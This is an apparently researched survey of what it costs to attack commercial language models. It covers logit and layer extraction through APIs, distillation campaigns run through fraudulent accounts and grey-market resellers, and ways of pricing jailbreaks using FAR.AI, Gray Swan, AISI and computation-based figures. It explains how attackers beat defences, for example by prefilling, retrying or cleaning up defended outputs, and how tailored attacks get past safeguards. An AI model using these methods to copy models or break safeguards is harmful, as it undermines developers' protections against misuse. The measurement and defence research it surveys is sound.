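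Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, worked out what that would cost at OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025.

| Model | Hidden size | Answers needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A model with 70 billion weights, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

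For babbage-002, the 2024 estimate for W with the full ambiguity was $12. The more complete version costs 88 times as much because it needs many more answers. Finding the hidden size h takes slightly more than h answers, but determining the shape of an ellipsoid takes about h²/2. Each answer also needs more queries as h grows, so doubling h multiplies the cost of the more complete version by at least eight.

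The main obstacle is computing time rather than fees. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling h multiplies it by 64. The researchers timed small cases on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, though they warn that this is only a rough guide. They see the difficulty as useful because, if producing logits that fit the ellipsoid is practically impossible without the weights, a third party who knows the shape could confirm that a disputed answer came from a particular company's model.

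Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extended the attack in a different way, recovering the actual logits from an interface that returns only the chosen token. Earlier attacks could recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But computers round larger numbers more coarsely, and carefully chosen biases can expose this rounding, which reveals the actual values. Chen and Gong recovered the whole last layer of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a hidden size of 64, apart from the usual mixing. It took about 14,300 queries per prompt, or 28 per logit. They also propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias, a fix that adds almost no overhead.

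Some facts about a model still cost very little to extract. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed a single query to work out the number format a commercial model uses for its logits. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. An attacker can learn something from this about how a company saves on computing, but far less than from a layer of weights.

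### A price with a date

Interfaces have continued to change, mostly to show less. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message saying that log probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether their absence was a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models show the top 20 values, and OpenAI's help pages still describe the bias setting for some models.

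*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of models sold through APIs, repeated the figures of under $20 and under $2,000 in November 2026. By then, the attack had not been available at those prices for more than two and a half years. OpenAI had declared ada and babbage obsolete before the original paper came out, and the combination of settings that made the attack cheap had been unavailable since 3 March 2024. A reader who took $20 as the current price would overestimate the danger to a company that shows only the chosen token, but the figure could be about right for a company that still offers both settings together.

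The dollar figure is accurate only for two models, one interface and the token prices of early 2024. The number of queries per logit, 0.25 with both settings or 3.7 with the bias alone, doesn't depend on what OpenAI charges, so anyone can use it to recalculate the cost at current prices.

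## Copying a model's behaviour through its API

A rival company can profit from a model that gives similar answers to a commercial one, but it has little use for an exact copy of a single layer. It can build a similar model by distillation. The rival collects prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. Stanford's Alpaca project used this method on a small scale in 2023.

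The student has its own weights, usually fewer than the teacher's, and they don't need to match the teacher's. Distillation also works with text alone, so a company can't stop it by hiding log probabilities. The most useful text is the reasoning a teacher writes before its answer, because the student can learn from it how to break a problem into steps. Copies vary in quality, so a price for distillation means little without a measure of how good the copy is.

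### A budget in three parts

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe a distiller by three things:

- **Query budget (Q):** the usual limit on the number of requests.
- **Data budget (D):** the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- **Interface profile (P):** what the API lets customers send and see, and what the company does to an answer before returning it. For example, some APIs let customers write the first words of the answer (prefilling), and some show only a summary of the model's reasoning.

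An attacker with 1,000 prompts and 3,000 requests can send each prompt three times and keep the best answers. An attacker with 10,000 prompts and the same number of requests has to choose which prompts to send. Stating only the query budget would hide this difference, which matters because repeating a prompt costs only a fee, while somebody has to write or find each new one. The interface also matters, as it alone changed Finlayson and colleagues' price for a complete set of outputs by a factor of 40.

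Libon and colleagues count everything the attacker does on their own computers as free, including cleaning up the answers and training the student, because a company can limit requests but can't control what customers do with the answers. That makes sense for testing a defence, but it leaves out GPUs and salaries, which may be a large part of the attacker's total cost. Q also doesn't show how the attacker got the requests, since it is the same whether ten million requests go through one paid account or 20,000 fake ones.

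### One defence, several attackers

Libon and colleagues tested their framework on antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani and colleagues published in 2025. As the teacher writes, the defence nudges it towards tokens that would make a student worse, which it estimates using a small stand-in student. This also makes the teacher worse. At the strongest setting that Libon and colleagues considered practical, accuracy on school maths problems fell by about 20% for the teacher and about 40% for the student.

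That result assumed an attacker who asked each of 5,231 problems once and trained on the unedited answers. The defended answers often contained obvious junk, such as line after line of "xD" following a correct calculation. Training on unedited answers from the stronger defence settings left the student worse than before. When the researchers deleted repeated text, the student did considerably better, and it gained from distillation at every setting where the teacher stayed at least 70% accurate.

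Next they raised the query budget and asked again, up to twice, whenever the teacher got a problem wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, the three weakest of the defence's five settings had almost no effect on the student. If an answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the 5,231 extra requests raise the attacker's bill from about $26 to about $52 at those settings.

For the stronger settings, the attacker had the budget an honest customer would need. If a customer needs 1.5 requests on average to get a correct answer, the attacker also gets 1.5 requests per problem. This undid most of the damage to the student model. A company that weakens its model's answers to deter copying makes honest customers pay for the extra attempts too.

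Prefilling each of the teacher's answers with the word "First" cost the attacker nothing and raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. Fixing the first word makes the teacher's next words more predictable, so the defence's nudges change fewer of them. DeepSeek's API allows prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

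The experiments cover only one defence, with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. Asking again helps only if the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. School maths problems come with solutions, but a request to redesign a program usually doesn't, so extra queries may help less with such requests.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges (each a request and its answer) from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published that September, reported much larger numbers.

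| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

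The companies used their accounts at very different rates. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, fewer than six per account per day, so a single account would look like an ordinary customer's.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot got those prompts from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot passed their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude, and Anthropic suspects that it ran a free trial partly to attract more users. A company with many users can therefore collect many prompts at almost no extra cost, while a small laboratory has to write or buy them.

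Some distillers do not need a query budget of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training data. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells access to American models, and Anthropic believes it did this to collect the exchanges. The service's customers pay for the queries, so the distiller could even earn income from the fees.

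These figures come from Anthropic's own logs. Outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue. It identified the companies responsible from internet addresses, account data and similar evidence. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The totals also don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

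In the same week, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Some details look careless, as the list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

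The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Antidistillation sampling works on the same principle, so a company following this advice should test its method against attackers who clean up answers and ask again. Altering only suspects' answers would at least leave most honest customers unaffected.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies the next day. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and says the accusations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It also calls American companies' regional restrictions unfair terms. In an earlier statement, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

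Both sides agree that distillation is normal. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The disagreement is over permission. Distilling a model with its publisher's permission is different from signing up under false names for a service the company isn't allowed to use. The ministry's September statement doesn't mention fake accounts. It also combines a flat denial with the argument that everyone does it, and the two are hard to reconcile. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* points out the same combination in the ministry's first reply in July.

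### The fees at list price

How much would the exchanges have cost an ordinary paying customer? The answer depends on their length and on the price per token:

cost = exchanges × (prompt tokens × prompt price + answer tokens × answer price)

If the prompt and the answer each have 1,000 tokens, and prompts cost $5 and answers $25 per million tokens, an exchange costs $0.005 + $0.025 = $0.03. These token counts and prices are assumed, not reported. But several campaigns targeted coding agents, whose requests often include the whole session so far. With 20,000 tokens in the prompt and 2,000 in the answer, an exchange costs $0.15.

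| Company | Fees for short exchanges | Fees for long exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $4.5 million | $22.7 million |
| Moonshot | $690,000 | $3.5 million |
| DeepSeek | $363,000 | $1.8 million |
| Zhipu | $102,000 | $510,000 |
| Xiaomi | $12,000 | $60,000 |

If a leading American model cost $100 million to train, Alibaba's fees would come to between 5% and 23% of that. This comparison understates the cost of distillation, because Alibaba also had to train its own Qwen models before they could learn much from Claude. The fees mainly replace the research and data collection otherwise needed to reach the same quality.

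DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call this misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got by distillation. API fees alone would add little, since even 10 million short exchanges would cost $300,000, or about 5% of DeepSeek's figure. The agencies have a stronger point if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, but that is very hard to estimate.

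### The price of getting in

A customer in China can't pay the list price for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell it there. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, lists the other barriers as phone verification, credit card requirements and live face checks. He draws on research by Zilan Qian to describe a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person. In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian observes that each new control has produced its own evasion business.

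People who use this market often pay less than ordinary customers. Uren puts the discount at as much as 70% to 90%, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes it partly to stolen credentials. Resellers also collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several users and sell the logs. A 90% discount would cut Alibaba's $4.5 million to $450,000.

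Some grey-market resellers charge for Claude but send the requests to a cheaper model, so a distiller who doesn't check would train the student on the wrong teacher's outputs. Checking takes staff time and extra queries, which neither the list price nor the grey-market price includes.

An attacker who opens accounts directly can pay more for them than for the queries. Uren reports that Anthropic, in a letter to American lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with that of the 151 million exchanges in the table, so the two figures can't be added. At $0.03 an exchange, the fees come to $864,000, or about $35 per account. Accounts at $5 each would add only $125,000. If the attacker had to recruit a person for each account at $100, the accounts would cost $2.5 million, almost three times the fees.

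For Moonshot's ten-day operation, the requests would have cost about $9,000 at $0.03 each, while 5,380 accounts would have cost $26,900 even at $5 each. Spreading requests across many accounts helps to avoid detection, but it makes each request more expensive. These totals probably overstate what a distiller pays, because the networks that run the accounts serve many customers. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

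Legal risk is harder to estimate in dollars. It is small for a company with no business in the United States, but Alibaba operates there and has shares listed in New York. If its managers thought there was a 1% chance of sanctions that would cost it $1 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million, more than twice the fees for short exchanges. So far the threat has been weak. Uren notes that the US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

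The price per query is therefore a much better measure of what copying a model takes for some attackers than for others. A start-up in a country where Anthropic sells Claude could collect 50,000 short exchanges from a single account for about $1,500, and would mainly risk losing the account or being sued for breaking the terms of use. The same start-up in China would also have to find a reseller and check that the answers really came from Claude. A tenfold increase in the price of a short exchange would raise Alibaba's bill to about $45 million, which a company of its size could still afford if the copied abilities were valuable enough.

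Uren expects anything short of an outright ban to have little effect, because the grey market earns too much to disappear. Alibaba's response to one shutdown supports his view. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Safeguards on the model itself did more in at least one case. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

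## What it costs to break a chatbot's safeguards

Like Zhipu's staff, anyone who wants help that a chatbot's developer trained it to refuse can look for a model with weaker safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give such help anyway. Papers on jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, but someone choosing between models also needs to know what each success costs.

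### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a thorough attack succeeds on 90% of requests and costs $45 per request on average, while a quick attack succeeds on 20% and costs $2. Both averages include the money spent on requests where the attack failed. The cost per success is

average spending per request ÷ success rate

which comes to $50 for the thorough attack and $10 for the quick one. The quick attack is the better buy for someone who would be content with an answer to any of the requests. Someone who needs one particular answer can't rely on it, because it fails four times in five and may fail for the same reason on every retry. That person could still try the quick attack first and use the thorough one only after a failure. If the two attacks fail independently of each other, this costs $2 + 0.8 × $45 = $38 per request and succeeds 92% of the time, or about $41 per success.

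*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to test a defence that makes a model assess the whole conversation before each answer. It measures the attacker's effort in units that suit each attack, such as messages or attempts, rather than dollars. In one test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request, and requests that never succeeded apparently counted as ten attempts. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

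| Model | Success within ten attempts | Average attempts per request | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| The same, with the defence | 38.3% | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.8% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with the defence | 16.7% | 9.2 | 55.1 |

On Llama, the defence cut the success rate by a factor of about 2.4 and made each success more than five times as expensive, because the attacker also had to work longer.

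Miah and colleagues also tested seven attacks that spread a request over a conversation. With the defence, each success took between 3.1 and 122 times the resources it took without it. The 122 comes from an attack whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or two of the 120 requests. A third success would have lowered the multiplier to about 80. Attackers would also avoid the attack that the defence stops best, so the 3.1 is probably the more useful figure. The multipliers don't show which attack takes the fewest resources, because they leave out what each attack took without the defence, and the seven attacks use different units.

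Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but discount slow successes. Every extra call to the model gives the company that runs it another chance to notice, so a success counts for less the more calls it took:

value of a success = 1 − 0.2 × (extra calls ÷ maximum extra calls)²

A success on the first call counts as 1, one that uses half of the allowed calls as 0.95, and one that uses all of them as 0.8. In tests on three models with about 7 billion weights each, a gradient-based attack with up to 250 steps had success rates of 46% to 54%, which became scores of 39% to 45%. For an attack that makes only one call, the score equaled the success rate.

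A second multi-step attack lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, for example from 60% to 48%, because it always used its full budget of 20 steps and so every success got the maximum discount. The formula also gives the same discount for 20 calls out of 20 as for 250 out of 250, although 250 calls give a company many more chances to catch the attacker. The researchers chose the 20% maximum themselves, and an attacker who fears losing an expensive account would probably choose a larger one.

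### FAR.AI's prices for a universal jailbreak

Someone with a long harmful project needs many answers, so a jailbreak that works once is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way of prompting that makes a model comply with most harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has estimated what it costs to find one.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that FAR.AI ran in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, that can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester picked another 500 by hand. The team tried these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

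Running every candidate on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds. It first tested each candidate on eight requests in each area and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It then tested these on 24 new requests with the same pass mark. Finally, it ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests for the area and called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

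| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average fees per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak counts here if it is universal in at least one of the five areas. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the slightly older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every candidate jailbreak.

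The $58 is the total spent on testing Grok, about $3,700, divided by 63. It is the price for someone who picks candidates at random, and skill lowers it a great deal. On Grok, 6% of the random candidates worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. An expert would therefore need to test only two or three candidates on either model. The fees would be small, and most of the cost would be the expert's time, which FAR.AI did not price.

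### From an average to one attacker's bill

A real attacker can stop after finding one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled somebody who does. Their estimate is roughly a product of four things:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens used and the company's API prices. The number of attempts per candidate jailbreak depends on how the attacker tests. The modelled attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The rest get a full test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are.

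Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the quick check, and one in 20 is universal. The quick check's eight requests are among the 103 in the full test, so a candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average. Testing 20 candidates takes 350 attempts and costs $35. Without the quick check, it takes 2,060 attempts and costs $206.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the working jailbreaks share most of their ingredients. The researchers reason that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. That makes sense for measuring how well a model is defended, but it doesn't quite fit the attacker in the formula, who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success. If ten candidates in 1,000 work, that attacker needs about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more afterwards,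 because a developer who blocks one of ten near-copies probably blocks the other nine too.

The next table gives the estimates for both kinds of attacker.

| Area | Grok 4.5, quick check first | Grok 4.5, no quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, quick check first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
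| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Testing in a sensible order makes the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper. The estimates also depend on the length of the quick check. For lengths from one request to 30, the median estimate across the five areas ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break at every setting, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

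The two kinds of price are easy to confuse. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber area. That seems to be the average spending per jailbreak found there, whereas the modelled attacker pays $206. The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area. In the technical report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the random search found none that was universal in biology. The announcement gives a price under $300 for breaking Gemini, but the modelled attacker pays more than that in every area.

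These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and according to the announcement they aren't market prices. Eleven people did the technical work. If each spent a month on it at the $400 a day assumed for the evasion contest, their labour would cost about $88,000. An attacker could skip much of this work, such as having specialists review the test requests, but would still have to build a similar toolkit. The estimate also leaves out the risk of being caught. An account that sends hundreds of requests about weapons is fairly conspicuous, and a real attacker might have to replace it several times.

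An attacker who pays these prices may still get a wrong answer, because the three automated graders checked whether each answer was compliant, relevant and specific, but not whether it was correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent research finding that jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities, so wrong answers may be less of a problem for attackers than they used to be.

### When a search finds nothing

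For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the report gives a lower bound of $14,200 in each area. Such a bound comes from a search that finds nothing. If three in every 1,000 random candidates worked, a search of 1,000 would find at least one about 95% of the time. A search of 1,000 that finds none therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than three in 1,000 work, so an attacker who picks at random should expect to try at least about 330 before finding one that works.

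The bound in dollars should depend on the price of each try. But wherever the search found nothing, the report gives the same $14,200 for all four models and both kinds of attacker, even though the quick check makes a big difference everywhere else. The researchers seem to have applied one common ceiling, so the figure roughly indicates how far the search went. It doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to break.

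It also applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. They treat the test as a minimum standard, so passing it doesn't mean a model is secure.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. That repair probably contributed to the clean result.

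The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it looks, because the automated graders missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked by hand. At that rate, a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Grader error can't fully explain the absence, though, because the graders also missed 27% of the successful explosives jailbreaks. That would cap the score at 73%, yet the team found universal jailbreaks for explosives. The best jailbreaks presumably produce answers that are easier to recognise, but the graders may still have missed a few universal ones in biology.

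### Newer models and weaker ones

FAR.AI's prices are for models available in July 2026. For newer models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026 the chance was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts to get one chemical request past Astra's safeguards and about 18 to get one past Neon's.

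These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because a single successful attempt achieves much less than a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan also gives no dollar costs. Its attacks come from public contests, where participants' skill varied widely. By one set of its figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% worked. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, ever succeeded, so the average success rate doesn't describe the majority who never did or the people who broke models repeatedly.

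Some models cost almost nothing to break. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. An attacker who only needs a reasonably capable model can choose whichever adequate one is cheapest to break. Better safeguards on Fable 5 therefore raise the attacker's costs only to the extent that Fable 5 is more useful than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5.

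### Counting computation

Dollar prices go out of date whenever a company changes its fees. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure attacks in arithmetic operations instead, much as cryptographers use the work factor. Their basic formula is

operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 8 billion weights performs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. Computing a gradient adds roughly twice that number. The researchers count everything the attacker runs: the target model, the gradients, any second model that helps with the attack, and a grader that classifies each answer as a success or failure.

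They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations per request so far. Suppose each step of an attack takes 10 trillion operations, 30 of 100 requests succeed at the first step, and 22 more succeed at the second. The first 30 use one step each and the other 70 use two, so the average after two steps is (30 × 10 + 70 × 20) ÷ 100 = 17 trillion. Since 52% have now succeeded, the attack's "computation to 50% success" is 17 trillion operations.

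Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on several small models with public weights, allowing at most ten steps per request. One kind uses gradients, another has a second language model revise the prompt, and the third uses ready-made templates. The next table shows the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, for Tulu 3, an 8-billion-weight model with a version available from each stage of its training.

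| Version of Tulu 3 | Gradients | Revision by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers (SFT) | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences (DPO) | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After the final stage (RLVR) | 504 | 72 | 26 |

On the DPO version, the gradient attack needed almost 13 times as much computation as the template attack. It also succeeded less often, on 52% of requests after ten steps, compared with 67% for the template attack and 75% for revision by a second model. All three attacks broke the finished model more easily than the SFT version, so later training had undone part of the earlier safety work.

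This supports the claim that real attackers have little reason to compute gradients, but the cost of computing is probably not what deters them. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU to run on 200 requests, and each of the other two attacks took 30 minutes to an hour. At $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request for the gradient attack and up to a cent for the others. A few cents won't deter someone who wants a harmful answer badly enough to attack a model.

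Getting gradient access is the bigger obstacle, because an attack prepared on a substitute model may not work on the target. In one experiment, the success rate of attacks prepared on a model with 0.5 billion weights and used on one with 8 billion levelled off at 15%, despite extra computation. A substitute more similar to the target might have done better.

The limit of ten steps also puts the gradient attack at a disadvantage. In Menon and Cheng's experiments, where it had up to 250 steps, it beat the single-call attack on two of the three models, by 54% to 16% in one case. An attacker who has the weights and is willing to wait can therefore gain something from gradients, but might also get most of what they want from a template within minutes.

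Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights in the Qwen2.5 family multiplied the computation needed for the gradient attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8. A company that tested only gradient attacks would therefore greatly overestimate how much protection it got from using a larger model. Extra safety training on a 4-billion-weight model made the template attack slightly harder, raising the computation it needed from 21 to 25 trillion operations, but made the gradient attack easier. The gradient attack had never reached a 50% success rate on the original model, and it reached that rate on the safety-trained version with 189 trillion operations.

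The totals need some caution because they don't seem to fit the formula. The grader has 8 billion weights and processes about 2,000 tokens for each answer, which should take about 32 trillion operations. But in the table, the template attack reaches 50% success on the first version of Tulu 3 with only 9 trillion operations in total. The researchers may have counted the grader differently from how they describe it. An attacker could also read the answer instead of using a grader.

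A measure of computation also leaves out the things that usually limit an attacker, which are working time and, as Menon and Cheng object, the risk of detection. Ehghaghi and colleagues themselves call the number of operations a proxy that ignores some practical constraints.

### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the time its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the team had found one in every system it tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

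In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the time needed to break safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. On one model, biological requests took about 5 hours, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes. FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreaks with its random search, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found up to a fivefold difference between kinds of harm within a single model. Results from several methods therefore suggest that how hard a model's safeguards are to break depends on the subject.

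Davies also reported that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break, and that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Strong safeguards apparently require dedicated work. Timm and colleagues similarly attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

The times did not keep rising by factors of 40 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some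 within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

A failed search for a jailbreak is weak evidence of what one would cost. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and set its bound at $14,200. At $200 an hour, a generous rate for a specialist, AISI's six hours cost $1,200, while $14,200 would pay for 71 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI improved its safeguards in between and FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. But AISI expected more jailbreaks even after the repairs, so the true cost may well be below FAR.AI's bound.

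Most people would need more than six hours. Davies's team had worked on jailbreaks for two years, and the six hours don't include that experience. The institute also works closely with developers, so its testers may have better information than a stranger would. Someone with no background in jailbreaking might search for weeks and find nothing, just as three quarters of Gray Swan's contestants never succeeded.

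Developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard against universal jailbreaks, mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". At $50 an hour, even 2,000 hours would be worth $100,000. This isn't the price of a jailbreak, because the total includes the hours of everyone who failed, and one person with the right idea may need only an afternoon. Hours of failed searching are still worth publishing, because AISI's times cover only successful searches and so don't show how many hours of attack a well-defended model can withstand.

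### A ceiling that can drop

Each successful attack sets an upper bound on the money or time needed to break a system. If someone found a jailbreak for $58, the cheapest one costs $58 or less. A failed search sets a lower bound only for the method that failed. The lowest published figure can therefore fall as new attacks are found, but it can rise only if the developer changes the system, as happened when the time AISI needed went from minutes to hours.

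The price of breaking a defence can fall suddenly when attackers tailor their attack to it. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the attacks Nasr and colleagues tailored to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. Suppose a defence lets through 1% of standard attempts and each attempt costs $1, so the cost per success is $100. If a tailored attack costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, the cost per success drops to about $2.20.

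Someone first has to develop the tailored attack, though. If that takes $5,000 of expert time, it pays off only for an attacker who wants more than about 51 successes, since each one saves about $98. For anyone who wants ten harmful answers, the standard attack is still cheaper, at $100 per answer. In that case, the defence would raise the price for amateurs but do little against a well-funded group.

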